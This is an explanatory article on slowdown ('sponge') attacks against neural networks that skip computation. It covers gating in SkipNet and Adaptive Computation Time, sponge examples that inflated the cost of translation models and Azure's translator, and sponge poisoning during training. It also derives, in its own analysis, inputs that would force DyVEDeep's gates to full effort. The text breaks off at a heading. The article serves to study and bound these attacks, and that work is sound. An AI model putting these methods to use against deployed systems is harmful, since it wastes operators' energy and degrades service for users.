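# Can Adversarial Inputs Exhaust Neural Networks That Skip Computation?

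## What does it mean for a network to do less work on easy inputs?

Adaptive inference means running a trained neural network so that the amount of computation depends on the input. An image classifier may use only part of its network for a photograph of one cat on a plain carpet, but all of it for a crowded street. The saving matters on phones, sensors and cars, where batteries and processors are small, and in data centres, where the operator pays for every query. However, it also means that an attacker who controls the input has some control over how much computation the network does, and therefore over its energy use and response time.

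### What one run of a network costs

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights that training has fixed, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the subject, write the calculation for one unit as

$$y_j = f\Bigl(\sum_i W_{ij}\,x_i + b\Bigr)$$

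where the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $W_{ij}$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. The results $y_j$ are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. A forward pass carries one input from the first layer to the last. Using a trained network in this way is inference, as opposed to training.

Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. LeNet, a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits, uses 341,000 of them per image. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, uses 3.9 billion, and the 152-layer version uses 11.3 billion. According to figures from Sze and colleagues, going from 50 layers to 152 multiplies the work by 2.9 and lowers the error rate by about one percentage point. So most images get the same result from both networks,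 but the larger one does the extra work on every image.

Operations are easy to count, and for a given network and input the count is the same on every machine. But the owner pays for energy, and the user notices latency, the time between request and answer. Both follow the operation count only loosely, partly because moving numbers in and out of memory often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic does. *CARB* (Nguyen and Pan, 2026) measured 13,419 configurations of image networks on graphics processors. The operation count correlated at 0.91 with energy and at 0.89 with latency, which makes it a decent first estimate of both. But energy was 35.4 times higher for large batches (groups of inputs processed together) on a busy chip than for small batches on a lightly used one, while latency was only 11.2 times higher. Energy per operation also fell by a factor of 5.9 between batches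 of one to four inputs and batches of 17 to 64.

Skipping operations can even make a system slower. *vSkipper* (2026) tests FlexiDepth, a language model that skips some of its layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model skipped 8 of its 32 layers on average, but it produced 21.0% fewer tokens per second with one request at a time and 14.6% fewer with eight. The software that serves language models is designed for every request in a batch to pass through every layer, so a batch of eight has to run any layer that at least one of its tokens needs. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) gives another reason, which is that each step takes a fixed amount of time to load the weights from memory, however few tokens are left to process.

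So claims about savings and claims about attacks both have to state their unit. Forcing FlexiDepth to run the eight layers it skips would add a third to the operations in its layers, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much longer the user would wait.

### Gates, and the price of opening them all

A static network runs every layer on every input. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the alternatives, writes the static network's forward pass as a chain of functions, $\mathbf{y} = \mathcal{F}^L \circ \dots \circ \mathcal{F}^1(\mathbf{x})$, where each $\mathcal{F}$ is a layer. Adaptive inference adds gates to this chain. A gate is a rule or a small network that determines, for each input, whether a piece of computation runs, is skipped, or runs in an approximate form that takes less computation.

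SkipNet is a clear example. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *SkipNet*, started from ResNets, whose layers come in blocks with a shortcut around each one, so that the signal can pass even if the block does nothing. They placed a small gating network in front of each block:

$$\mathbf{x}^{i+1} = G^i(\mathbf{x}^i)\,F^i(\mathbf{x}^i) + \bigl(1 - G^i(\mathbf{x}^i)\bigr)\,\mathbf{x}^i, \qquad G^i(\mathbf{x}^i) \in \{0,1\}$$

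The gate outputs either 1, which runs the block, or 0, which skips the block's arithmetic and passes its input on unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained the gates to balance a reward for each skipped block against the loss from wrong answers.

The cost of a single input $x$ in such a network is

$$C(x) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \bigl(a_i + g_i(x)\,b_i\bigr)$$

Here $c_0$ is the work that every input needs, $a_i$ is the work needed to run the $i$-th gate, $b_i$ is the work needed to run the block it controls, and $g_i(x)$ is 1 if that block runs and 0 if the gate skips it. An early exit, which stops the pass at an intermediate classifier once the prediction looks reliable enough, sets every later term to zero. For a gate that lowers numerical precision, $g_i(x)$ is effectively between 0 and 1. Work can be measured in operations, joules or seconds, but the sum is only approximate in seconds, for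 the reasons that FlexiDepth illustrates.

When every $g_i$ is 1, the network does $c_0 + \sum_i (a_i + b_i)$ work, which is the work of the full network plus the overhead of the gates. No input can require more, because a skip-only gate, by definition, can leave out parts of a fixed network but cannot add any. The system's headroom is this maximum divided by the average work on ordinary inputs. It is the largest factor by which an attacker can raise the work per input above that average.

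If all blocks cost the same, each gate costs a fraction $\alpha$ of a block, ordinary inputs run a share $p$ of the blocks, and $c_0$ is small, then

$$\text{headroom} \approx \frac{1 + \alpha}{p + \alpha}$$

Wang and colleagues tried three gate designs, which need about 19%, 12.5% and 0.04% as much computation as a block. With the 19% gate and every block running, the network does roughly 19% more work than the same network without gates, so a fully successful attack would leave the owner worse off than having no gates. With the 0.04% gate, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the headroom is about $1/p$. SkipNet with this gate saved 30% of the computation on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories), 37% and 50% on two sets of small images, and 86% on a set of house numbers. The corresponding headrooms, counted in operations, are about 1.4, 1.6, 2 and 7, because the more computation a skip-only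 gate saves, the more an attack can add back.

These figures are upper limits set by the architecture, and there may be no input that opens every gate. Experiments usually find inputs that require a lot of computation without showing that no other input requires more. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively checked.

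Some gates instead control how many times a network repeats a step. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets a network apply the same step to an input repeatedly. After each step, a "halting unit" produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the running total reaches 0.99. If the unit gives 0.5 every time, the network stops after 2 steps. If it gives 0.001, the network takes 990. The amount of computation is now $c_0 + N(x)(a + b)$, where $N(x)$ is the number of steps, and nothing in the architecture bounds $N(x)$. The worst case for this open-ended gate is whatever limit someone imposes from outside.

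Graves found that a network under no constraint tends to keep computing for as long as it can, because stopping means making a prediction and risking an error. He added a penalty for computation time to the training objective, and a hard limit that he set to 100 steps in most experiments. The trained networks stopped far short of the limit, which served mainly as a safeguard early in training. The penalty shapes what a network does on data like its training data but guarantees nothing about other inputs, so an adversarial input could make a network that averages five steps run for all 100, about 20 times its usual computation. Language models that write one token at a time until they produce an end marker have the same structure, with the provider's token limit in place of Graves's 100 steps.

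In *SoK*, Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between systems that vary the work inside one forward pass and systems that vary the number of iterations. They add a group that varies the number of outputs, such as the boxes an object detector draws, which later stages must then process.

### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misbehave. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first revealing this weakness. In the familiar version, the attacker wants a wrong answer, such as a classifier labeling a stop sign as something else.

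The altered input is $x + \delta$, and the attacker has to keep the size of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|$, within a budget $\varepsilon$. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) surveys several attacks, one of which uses a budget of 16/255. This lets each value move by up to 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other attackers leave most of the picture alone and paste a conspicuous patch into a corner, where the limit is the patch's area.

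Attackers find $\delta$ with a method similar to training. Training computes how the error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how some objective would change with each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that improves the objective, trims $\delta$ to fit the budget, and repeats. The objective can be either a wrong answer or more computation.

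A gate's output jumps between 0 and 1, which gives an attacker no direction to follow, but the gate usually computes that output from a smooth number that the attacker can follow instead. In SkipNet this number is a score between 0 and 1, and the block runs if the score is at least 0.5, so an image that scores 0.45 needs only a small change. Goyal and colleagues argue that any method that ties computation to such smooth signals has the same vulnerability. This is a good reason to expect some success, but how much is uncertain, since a change that opens one gate may close another, and $C(x)$ reaches its maximum only when all the gates are open together.

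The recipe also requires access to the weights, which only a white-box attacker has. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, and must either build a substitute model and hope that the perturbation transfers, or try many inputs and keep the most effective ones. Even if a service returns only a label, without probabilities, an attacker trying to increase computation can measure how long it takes to respond, and Gu and colleagues point to black-box attacks guided by timing alone. White-box results are more common in the literature and show the most about what is possible in principle, but black-box results matter more for a public service.

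Attackers who can tamper with the training data or the weights have other ways to make a network do more work. When we ask about adversarial inputs, we assume that the network's owner trained and installed it honestly.

### Attacks on availability

Computer security distinguishes confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the results are right) and availability (the system responds when someone needs it). Research on adversarial examples has mostly concerned integrity. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, research on neural networks began to address availability with sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to maximise a network's energy use or running time. A slowdown attack is any crafted input that makes adaptive inference do more work than an ordinary input would.

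Correctness and availability can fail independently. A slowdown attack may leave the prediction unchanged, and attackers often add a term to their objective to ensure this. An operator who monitors only accuracy will then see nothing wrong. Each request can also be well formed, normal in size and sent at a normal rate, unlike in an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic.

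Ordinary software offers an older precedent. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed how to deliberately trigger the worst case in programs that are fast on average but slow in the worst case. Its main target was the hash table, which files items into buckets according to a number computed from each item. Normally the items spread out, and adding one takes almost no time. If they all land in the same bucket, the program has to look through every earlier item each time it adds one, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. Crosby and Wallach used about an hour of computing time to generate strings that collide in two versions of the programming language Perl. One version took 6,506 seconds to store about 90,000 strings designed to collide in it, but less than two seconds to store a similar set designed for the other version.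 The attack also slowed Bro, a program that monitors networks for intruders, from 1,200 packets a second to 24. *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions* (2019) recounts how two researchers used the same idea against web servers in 2011.

*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* notes that regular expressions, the patterns programs use to search text, can be attacked in a similar way. Some matchers work by trial and error, and with a badly written pattern, each extra character in the text can double the number of possible matches to try. A single request of a few dozen characters can then keep a processor busy.

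Adaptive inference is closely similar, except that some gates limit how much an attacker can gain. In Perl, the ratio between attack and normal running was above 3,000 and would have grown with more strings. A skip-only gate fixes the maximum ratio in advance, at about 7 for SkipNet on house numbers and less than 2 on ImageNet. Open-ended gates are more like the hash table and need a work cap, a hard limit on computation, to protect them. Crosby and Wallach found such limits in some of the programs they examined. The Apache web server, for instance, accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, too few for the quadratic growth to matter.

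Goyal and colleagues and Rathnasuriya and colleagues give the attacker's problem essentially the same form:

$$\max_{\delta}\; C(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

with the added condition that $x + \delta$ is still a valid input. The usual measure of success is the amplification factor, the cost under attack divided by the cost on comparable ordinary inputs, and headroom is its ceiling. The attacker has costs too. Gu and colleagues separate the one-off expense of developing an attack from the expense of each delivery, and complain that most papers report only what the victim loses. The distinction matters a good deal in practice: a patch that takes days to compute but works on every image is cheap to use, while a perturbation that needs thousands of queries for each new image may cost the attacker more computation than it wastes. The question, then, is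 how close a perturbation within the budget can bring $C(x+\delta)$ to its maximum, and how much the attacker has to spend to find it.

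## What did sponge examples show about energy and latency?

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced inputs designed to maximize the energy or time a network uses. They tested ordinary networks, with no trained gates. Their attacker can send any input of a given size, such as 15 characters of text, or an image with the usual number of pixels and range of pixel values. There is no perturbation budget, so a sponge example can be obvious gibberish.

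Shumailov and colleagues define the energy gap as the difference between average and highest energy use. The headroom is the same gap written as a ratio. In the chip they simulated, fetching one 32-bit number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules, while multiplying two numbers takes 3.7. They had two hypotheses about why inputs of the same size might use different amounts of energy.

### Longer sequences and fewer zeros

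The "computation dimensions" hypothesis is about text, which a language model first splits into tokens. Common words usually get one token each, while unfamiliar strings break into many. A typical English vocabulary splits the 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped, it becomes 7 tokens, and "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", which is also 16 characters long, becomes 16. A translation model runs once for every token it writes, so the number of runs isn't fixed in advance. Each run depends on all the input tokens and all the output so far. More input tokens add computation to each run and more output tokens add runs, so the total computation can grow faster than either count.

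The other hypothesis, "data sparsity", concerns the zeros in a network's activations. Many networks use $\max(0, x)$, called ReLU, as the non-linear step in each layer. It turns every negative sum into zero, and multiplying a weight by zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums. Some specialised chips therefore use zero-skipping, in which they check each activation, leave out multiplications that involve a zero, and compress the stored activations to reduce memory traffic. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites an early measurement in which 44% of a network's operations, on average, involved a zero. An accelerator designed to skip them processed 1.37 times as many inputs per second.

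Zero-skipping acts as a skip-only gate on each multiplication. It requires no training and never changes the answer. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that how much an attacker can gain depends on how many zeros ordinary inputs produce.

### Searching for expensive inputs

For text, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring 10%. It then makes new inputs by joining the left part of one kept input to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. A white-box attacker scores inputs by an estimate of the number of operations, and a black-box attacker scores them by measured time or energy. Most searches levelled off within 100 rounds. Energy was a steadier measure than time, which varied with the state of the hardware.

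They used the same algorithm for images, mixing the pixels of two survivors at random, but white-box attackers also have a more direct method. L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows gradients, can adjust the pixels to minimise

$$-\sum_{a_l \in A} \|a_l\|_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $A$ is the set of all these lists, and $\|a_l\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Minimising the negative sum makes the activations as large as possible across all layers at once.

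Cinà and colleagues later pointed out a weakness in this objective. It rewards large activations, but the chip's saving depends only on how many activations are zero. A layer with activations (10, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 10 and a layer with (1, 1, 1, 1) has a norm of 2, although the second requires four times as many multiplications. The number of non-zero values would be the right target, but it changes in jumps, like the output of a gate.

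### Language models

The attack worked far better on text than on images. The table compares white-box sponge examples and random strings with natural text of the same length, giving each result as a multiple of the natural-text value. The graphics processor was a consumer model, and the simulated chip skips zeros.

| Task and input length | Random, GPU energy | Sponge, GPU energy | Sponge, GPU time | Sponge, simulated chip energy |
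|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (2016 model), 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× | 24.2× | 30.8× |
| English to German (2018 model), 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× | 30.6× |
| English to Russian (2019 model), 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× | 25.3× |
| English to French (2014 task), 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× | 4.7× |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× | 14.2× |

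With the 2016 German model, an ordinary 15-character input used 8.6 joules on the graphics processor and a sponge example used 239. Energy use rose somewhat faster than processing time in every task. The extra load sometimes heated the processor past the temperature at which it slows itself down, and sometimes crashed the driver software.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to longer sequences, and their figures support this. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary software for graphics processors does not generally skip zeros, so a loss of sparsity can hardly explain a 27-fold increase on that hardware. The increases for translation are also nearly the same on the graphics processor as on the simulated chip, which does skip zeros.

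On the simulated chip, natural English–German inputs used a mean of 1,572 millijoules, with a standard deviation of about 300, while the sponge examples used a mean of 48,446, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. We would expect so little variation if every sponge example ran until the model reached its maximum output length, although the paper doesn't say that they did. The English–French sponge examples still varied by 166 millijoules, so that search may have stopped short of the limit, which would explain the much lower factor. If this reading is right, the figure of 26 to 31 mostly reflects how the models were configured. Gu and colleagues likewise note that when later attacks on language models run to the configured limit, the reported factor is largely that limit divided by the normal output length.

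Random strings, which an attacker can produce without any search, raised the energy of translation by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 because the vocabulary splits them inefficiently. The full effect of sponge examples required access to the target model. Sponge examples made for one German translation model raised energy and time by factors of 26 to 43 on that model, but by only 1.6 to 3.3 on three other translation models.

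The reported size of the effect has changed over time. Shumailov and colleagues give a factor of 10 to 200 in the paper's online abstract, and *How to jam neural networks*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post announcing the work, mentions slowdowns of over 100 times. The revised text of May 2021 gives a factor of about 30 for the models the researchers ran themselves.

### The Azure translator

The much larger figure of 6,000 comes from Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service. Shumailov and colleagues ran the black-box genetic algorithm against it, with 50-character inputs, a pool of 500 and response time as the score. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average. In all four runs, they found inputs that took several seconds, with a maximum of 6. They paid for the roughly 200,000 queries they made and reported the problem to Microsoft.

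This is good evidence that an outsider can find very slow inputs by timing alone. The slowdown factor is harder to interpret because the researchers could not see the service's architecture, training data, energy use or any caching. They suspected a cache because slow inputs became fast when the search sent them again. A cache might also explain the 1-millisecond baseline, since an ordinary translation took at least 50 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics processor. Against a baseline of 50 milliseconds, 6 seconds would be a factor of 120.

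For some of the 50-character inputs, the service returned translations thousands of characters long, which again suggests that longer outputs caused the delay. It also gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9, so an operator who monitored only these scores would have had no warning.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier scales or crops every picture to the same size and runs once, so an attacker can't enlarge the input or make the network run more times. The attacker can only try to reduce the number of zero activations, which the simulated chip skips. Shumailov and colleagues tested seven classifiers on this chip, and sponge images used only about 1 to 3% more energy than natural photographs.

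In ResNet-18, a small member of the ResNet family, 86.9% of the values inside the network were non-zero on natural images. The L-BFGS attack raised this density to 89.6%. The theoretical maximum was 98.1%, calculated by passing the whole range of possible pixel values through the network as intervals and counting the values that stay at zero for every image. The attack therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible increase in density, and energy use rose by 3.1%.

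But the attack could not have raised energy use much anyway. With natural images, the simulated chip already used 87.1% of the energy of a chip without zero-skipping, so an attack could multiply its energy use by at most about 1.15. On DenseNet-121, another classifier, the attack raised density from 80.4% to 82.6%, close to the maximum of 82.9%. Energy use rose by only 3.6%, so even a perfect attack on such a network would hardly matter to its owner.

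The effect was also difficult to detect on real hardware. On an ordinary processor, sponge images for MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, used about 1.5% more energy, and establishing the difference took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image. On a graphics processor, random variation of more than 15% hid the difference.

Sponge examples support the general worry that inputs of the same size can require vastly different amounts of energy and time, and that an attacker can find the demanding ones with little knowledge of the system. They provide much less evidence that skipping computation is a weakness. Nearly all of the effect came from making an open-ended process run longer, as later attacks do with models that write out long chains of reasoning. When attackers could only make a model do the work it would otherwise have skipped, the increase was a few percent.

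### Why plain images produce fewer zeros

Later work explains why the attack on zeros is so weak. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that sponge images, and the natural photographs with the fewest zeros, tend to have large areas of flat colour. Plain pictures activate more of the network than busy ones.

Their explanation follows one value through three steps. A convolution compares each small area of the image with a pattern, and on a flat area the response is close to zero because there is no pattern to match. Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales the response $x$ by constants that training has fixed. Finally, ReLU keeps the result if it is positive. This happens when $x$ is above the threshold

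$$\theta = \hat\mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{\hat\sigma + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and variance of the responses during training, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the learned shift and scale, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In common classifiers $\theta$ is more often negative than positive. Responses clustered around zero are then all slightly above the threshold, and they all survive. A busy picture gives widely spread responses, many of which fall below the threshold and become zeros.

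Müller and Quiring made sponge examples by drawing pixels from a very narrow random distribution, which gives a nearly uniform image. In ResNet-18, the density of ReLU outputs was 0.592 for natural photographs, 0.672 for L-BFGS sponges and 0.710 for the nearly uniform images. The older methods needed between 23 and 136 minutes per image, depending on the network, while the new one took practically no time. The images also worked on other classifiers, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target. An attacker who wants to be inconspicuous can instead pick from a public collection the photographs that produce the highest density.

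Müller and Quiring measured density, not energy. In the original experiment, a density increase of 0.089 went with 3.1% more energy, so an increase of 0.118 might mean around 4%. They give two reasons why it's hard to raise density further. The input's influence fades in deeper layers, and the convolutions in a layer respond to different patterns, so no single image suits them all.

It is unclear how reliably the original vision result can be reproduced. Müller and Quiring repeated both attacks and obtained densities close to the published ones, with average differences of −0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for L-BFGS. But according to Gu and colleagues, the researchers who developed SkipSponge, a later attack, could not reproduce the original results and found at most about 3% more energy use on the classifiers they tested. The effect on energy is very small in both accounts.

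### Building the waste into the network

An attacker who controls the training can do much more. Cinà and colleagues introduced sponge poisoning, in which the owner of a network pays someone else to train it, and that person trains it to produce few zeros on every input. This is a different threat from an adversarial input, but it shows how close to the ceiling a network can get.

Cinà and colleagues train the weights $w$ to minimise

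$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(x, y, w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x, w), \qquad E(x,w) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \frac{\phi_{k,j}^2}{\phi_{k,j}^2 + \sigma}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual error on the training set $D$. The attacker adds $E$, weighted by $\lambda$, on a small part $P$ of that set. When $\sigma$ is small, each activation $\phi_{k,j}$ adds almost 1 to $E$ if it is well away from zero and nothing if it is zero, so the sum smoothly approximates the number of non-zero activations. When the attack targeted the older norm instead, poisoned networks mostly used slightly less energy than clean ones.

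With the new target, energy use on the simulated chip rose by a factor of 1.12 to 1.57, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the clean network's. The largest increase was for VGG16, a large classifier, on photographs of faces. The clean version used 62.7% of the energy it would have used on a chip without zero-skipping, and the poisoned version used 98.4%, so the attack removed almost all of the saving. Controlling 15% of the training updates instead of 5% made little difference.

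Part of the difference from sponge images is that zero-skipping had been saving these networks more energy, 23 to 37%, so an attack could remove more savings. The rest is probably because changing the weights affects every layer directly, while an input mainly affects the early ones.

SkipSponge, a more modest variant, changes the constants $b$ in an already trained network. Gu and colleagues report that it needs less than 1% of the training data and raises energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%. Owners can undo some of this damage. Cinà and colleagues reversed the sign of $E$ and retrained, which worked but required more training resources than many owners had. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) instead removes redundant weights after training, which takes fewer resources and which many owners of small devices do anyway.

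There is little evidence from real devices. Wang, Huang and colleagues ran clean and poisoned versions of two MobileNets on two phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). On the phone with the newer chip, a long test used 16% of the battery with the clean networks and 20 to 21% with the most strongly poisoned ones, roughly a quarter more. On the older phone, the clean networks used 14 to 16% and the poisoned ones 16 to 19%. The researchers conclude that newer accelerators may be more vulnerable because they have more optimisations for an attack to undo.

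However, they also logged the current and voltage during the runs. For the stable part of the test on the newer phone, multiplying average power by running time indicates that the poisoned networks used between 4% less and 2% more energy than the clean ones. The battery readings were whole percentages and the phone was slowing itself down to avoid overheating, so the experiment doesn't establish an effect of 25%, and may not establish any effect.

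### Networks in which most values are zero

If headroom limits these attacks, they should work better on systems that skip more computation, such as spiking neural networks. Neurons in these networks stay silent until their input builds up past a threshold, then send a brief pulse, or spike, to the neurons they connect to. Chips designed for these networks do almost no work when nothing spikes, which makes them attractive for battery-powered sensors that run all day. Their computation is usually counted in synaptic operations, each of which is one spike arriving at one connection.

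Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three spiking networks that recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. The inputs are streams of on-or-off events from special cameras and microphones, so the attacker adds or removes events. The attack used access to the weights and a separate calculation for each input. It increased synaptic operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 and left the prediction unchanged in at least 98% of cases. Gu and colleagues report similar results for an earlier attack, which increased energy by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in spiking networks that classify ordinary images.

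These factors are much higher than the few percent for ordinary classifiers, as expected from the argument about headroom. But the attacker would have to sit between the sensor and the network and run an optimisation for every input, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos doubt that this could keep up with a live stream. They therefore computed a single fixed pattern, which took about a minute, and applied it to every input. An attacker might produce such a pattern with a fixed light in the camera's view. The fixed pattern increased synaptic operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, and Gu and colleagues report that it preserved just 73 to 91% of the predictions. The energy figures are estimates based on a published figure of 23.6 picojoules per operation on Intel's Loihi chip, and they exclude the power that the chip uses regardless of spikes.

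Activation sparsity may matter most today in large language models. For any given token, only some of a model's neurons are active, and some serving systems save work by computing only those. *SparSEEty* (2026) shows how closely the set of active neurons depends on the text. An attacker who watches which weights a protected server reads from memory can reconstruct the user's prompt and the model's response. This attack targets privacy, but the same dependence suggests that an attacker could write prompts that activate unusually many neurons.

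No published attack appears to do this to raise energy use, and Gu and colleagues list none in their September 2026 review of attacks on activation sparsity. If a model normally activates a share $p$ of the neurons in the affected layers, such a prompt could multiply the work in those layers by at most $1/p$, and the work in the rest of the model would stay the same. Making the model write a longer answer can keep adding work up to the provider's token limit, which may be why attackers of language models have concentrated on length.

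## Can approximate-computing gates be pushed back to full effort?

Zero-skipping leaves out only work that doesn't affect the answer. To save energy or time, approximate computing also accepts small errors in calculations that seem unimportant. *Securing Approximate Computing Systems via Obfuscating Approximate-Precise Boundary* (Yellu and Yu, 2022) gives examples from every level of a computer, such as refreshing memory less often, lowering the supply voltage and cutting loops short.

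Approximation gives an attacker something to exploit only when a gate approximates some inputs more than others, because otherwise the amount of computation never changes. *DyVEDeep* (Ganapathy, Ravindran and colleagues, 2017) added such gates to five trained image classifiers. The gates predict how critical each group of computations is for the current image, run the critical ones in full, and skip or approximate the rest. The number of operations fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 and the running time by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, while accuracy dropped by less than 0.5%.

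### Three gates and the inputs that would open them

DyVEDeep has three kinds of gate, all of which can only skip computation. The skipping rules below come from Ganapathy and colleagues, who did not consider attackers. The inputs that would defeat each rule are derived from those rules, not from experiments.

**Saturation prediction** works on single neurons. With ReLU, the exact value of a negative sum doesn't matter, and in one of the five networks 50 to 73% of the activations in the convolutional layers were zero. DyVEDeep therefore pauses each sum after the odd-numbered inputs. If the total so far is below a threshold $T$, the neuron outputs zero and the second half of the sum never runs. Full computation happens when

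$$s_j(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{odd}} w_{ij}\,x_i \;\ge\; T$$

so an attacker wants halfway sums to be high. What happens afterwards doesn't matter. The even-numbered inputs can pull the total back below zero, in which case the neuron outputs the same zero as before but has done twice the work. With zero-skipping, by contrast, an attacker gains nothing unless an activation that used to be zero becomes non-zero.

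**Neighbour estimation** works on feature maps, the grids of activations in a convolutional layer that each show where one pattern occurs in the image. DyVEDeep first computes every second activation in each direction, which is a quarter of the map. It then computes a remaining activation in full if its largest neighbour reaches one threshold, or if the gap between its largest and smallest neighbours reaches another. Otherwise, it uses the neighbours' average.

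An attacker needs to make only one-eighth of the map's activations large. If half of the sampled activations exceed the first threshold, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, every unsampled position has a large neighbour. DyVEDeep computes these positions without saturation prediction, because neurons in such surroundings rarely saturate. Under the rules as written, this pattern would force at least 15/16 of the map's full work, even if the rest of the sampled neurons stopped halfway.

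**Feature-map approximation** works on the input to a convolution, which multiplies each small window of activations $a_i$ by a set of weights $w_i$ and adds the products. If $\mu$ is the average activation in the map, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i = \mu\sum_i w_i + \sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\mu) \approx \mu\sum_i w_i$$

When a feature map is nearly uniform, DyVEDeep can replace the whole convolution with a single multiplication by the sum of the weights, which it stores in advance. It does this only if the map's variance is below one threshold and the sum of the absolute weights is below another. An attacker can't change the weights, but can force the full convolution by making the map less uniform. For large maps, DyVEDeep checks the variance region by region, so the attacker has to add variation to every region.

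Two of these gates respond to variation, so the sponge images of the previous section would probably be poor attacks on DyVEDeep. Nearly uniform images produce few zeros, so they might defeat saturation prediction, but they also produce flat feature maps that the other two gates can approximate. A high-contrast texture across the whole image would be a better starting point. Ganapathy and colleagues' visualizations support this, showing that DyVEDeep concentrates its effort on the horse or dog in a photograph and does little on the plain background.

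In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, neighbour estimation removed 31% of the operations, saturation prediction 19% and feature-map approximation 7%. An attacker would therefore gain most by targeting neighbour estimation. However, the gates sped up the two earliest convolutional layers by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the three later ones. Most of the savings an attacker would have to undo are therefore in the later layers, where the input has less influence, as Müller and Quiring found for sponge images.

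### How much a perfect attack could cost

Suppose the network without gates takes one unit of time. DyVEDeep takes $1/s$ on ordinary images, where $s$ is the speed-up, and this figure already includes the time spent on the gates. Ganapathy and colleagues put that overhead at 5% of the original network's running time on average. If an image opened every gate, the network would take $1 + 0.05$ units, and the headroom in running time would be

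$$\frac{1 + 0.05}{1/s} = 1.05\,s$$

With $s$ between 1.8 and 2.3, a perfect attack multiplies the ordinary running time by 1.9 to 2.4. The network would then take 5% longer to run than it would with no gates.

The calculation assumes that the overhead stays at 5% under attack. This is plausible because there is one check for each sampled neuron, each remaining position and each map or region, and the total barely depends on the image. But the overhead also includes bookkeeping and irregular memory access, which could grow when more scattered positions need computing. If the overhead doubled to 10%, the range would be 2.0 to 2.5.

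The factor also depends on the software used. Ganapathy and colleagues wrote their own convolution code and ran it on a single processor thread, because the optimised libraries process a whole layer as one matrix multiplication and can't skip individual neurons. They measured time and operations but not energy, so applying the same ceiling to battery drain is a guess.

The method for choosing the thresholds does not limit the damage an attack can do. It searches layer by layer, using 5% of the test images, for the most aggressive setting that keeps the accuracy loss below 0.5%. This measures average accuracy on ordinary images. The network could run every gate at full effort on an image and still give the right answer, and that image would count in the setting's favour. More aggressive thresholds reduce the computation used on ordinary images, which leaves more room for an attack to increase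 it. But they also move the value at which each gate opens further from ordinary values, so the attacker has to change the image more. It is therefore an open question whether systems with larger savings are easier or harder to attack in practice.

No attack on DyVEDeep or any of its three mechanisms appears to have been published. The surveys by Gu and colleagues (2026) and by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list none, although both cover attacks on many other kinds of gate. Such an attack would not be difficult to test, because the halfway sums, the neighbours' values and the variances all change smoothly with the pixels almost everywhere, so an attacker with the weights could follow their gradients.

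### Other gates on partial results

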